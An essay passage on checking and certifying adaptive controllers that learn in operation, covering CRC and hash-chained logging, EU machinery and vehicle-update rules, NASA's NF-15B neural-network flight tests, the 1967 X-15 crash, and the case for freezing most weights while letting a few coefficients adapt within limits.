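A CRC check still works between updates. The controller checks the old parameters, calculates the new ones and stores a new CRC with them. If the calculation goes wrong, the incorrect parameters would still get a valid CRC, so a second processor should repeat the calculation.

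The log can be small if few parameters adapt. Ten 32-bit values that change 100 times a second produce about 346 MB a day. Logging all of OpenPilot's weights 36 times a second would produce the same amount in less than half a second. A manufacturer could log only the data and recalculate the weights later, provided the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Including the previous entry's hash in each new entry makes later edits detectable, as long as the latest hash is also stored somewhere safe.

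The rules for this kind of learning differ between machines and cars. The Machinery Regulation prohibits changes during learning that could be hazardous, so it does not rule out changes within a range that the manufacturer has shown to be safe. Regulation 156 defines a software update as a "package", and a car that adjusts its own weights receives no package, so its learning seems to fall outside the update rules.

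### NASA's flight tests

In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. In an early phase, engineers let a network learn during flights but kept its output disconnected from the flight controls. Later, a network adjusted the commands of a conventional controller to reduce the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual response. Engineers limited the network's influence, and the pilot could return to the standard controls.

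The engineers imitated damage by freezing one of the two stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail. Pilots then flew in formation with and without learning. NASA's engineers reported in 2007 that learning generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft tended towards rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Engineers could have confirmed from a log that the network followed its learning rule exactly and still not have predicted this. The oscillations depended partly on the pilot, so the safety claim for an adaptive controller has to cover how people react to it.

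Adaptive control has failed in flight before. In 1967 an X-15 rocket aircraft came out of a spin and began to oscillate in pitch. Its adaptive controller, which was not a neural network, failed to reduce its gain, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

### Should a controller's parameters be frozen?

Freezing the parameters makes the identity claim much easier to check. Engineers can check every machine with the same version against the same hash, and they can pool the fleet's experience. If each of the 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had learned its own weights, their 24 million kilometres would be weaker evidence about any one of them. Freezing also prevents an intruder from changing the weights by feeding false sensor data to the learning rule.

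The strongest argument for adaptation is that machines change even when their controllers' parameters don't. Suppose the two-weight controller, with both weights at 0.5, runs a machine that now responds four times as strongly to each command. An error of 8 becomes −8, then 8 again, and never shrinks. Lowering both weights to 0.4 would fix this, because each step would then shrink the error to 60% of its previous size.

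However, the permitted range is also out of date. A weight of 1 is still allowed, but it would now triple the error at every step. The manufacturer therefore has to specify how much the machine may change before the range becomes invalid, and the controller has to detect when that happens.

Bounded adaptation is already common in cars. Engine controllers compensate for ageing parts and differences between engines by learning a correction to the amount of fuel. If the correction reaches a limit, the controller records a fault and turns on a warning light. The correction is a single quantity with a physical meaning, so engineers can choose sensible limits.

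Neural-Fly, a drone controller that Caltech researchers published in 2022, applies a similar idea to a neural network. The weights learned from earlier flights stay fixed, while a small set of coefficients adapts to the wind. An ordinary hash can verify the fixed weights, so only the coefficients need a permitted range and a record of changes.

This division is the best choice for most safety-relevant controllers that have to adapt. Nobody can set meaningful limits on millions of individual weights, and proofs that cover all the weights together are infeasible for large networks. If a few adaptive coefficients cannot compensate for a change in the machine, the manufacturer should retrain the network offline and certify the result as a new version. An aircraft that has just lost a control surface can't wait for retraining and certification, so NASA's experiments remain relevant despite their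 mixed results.
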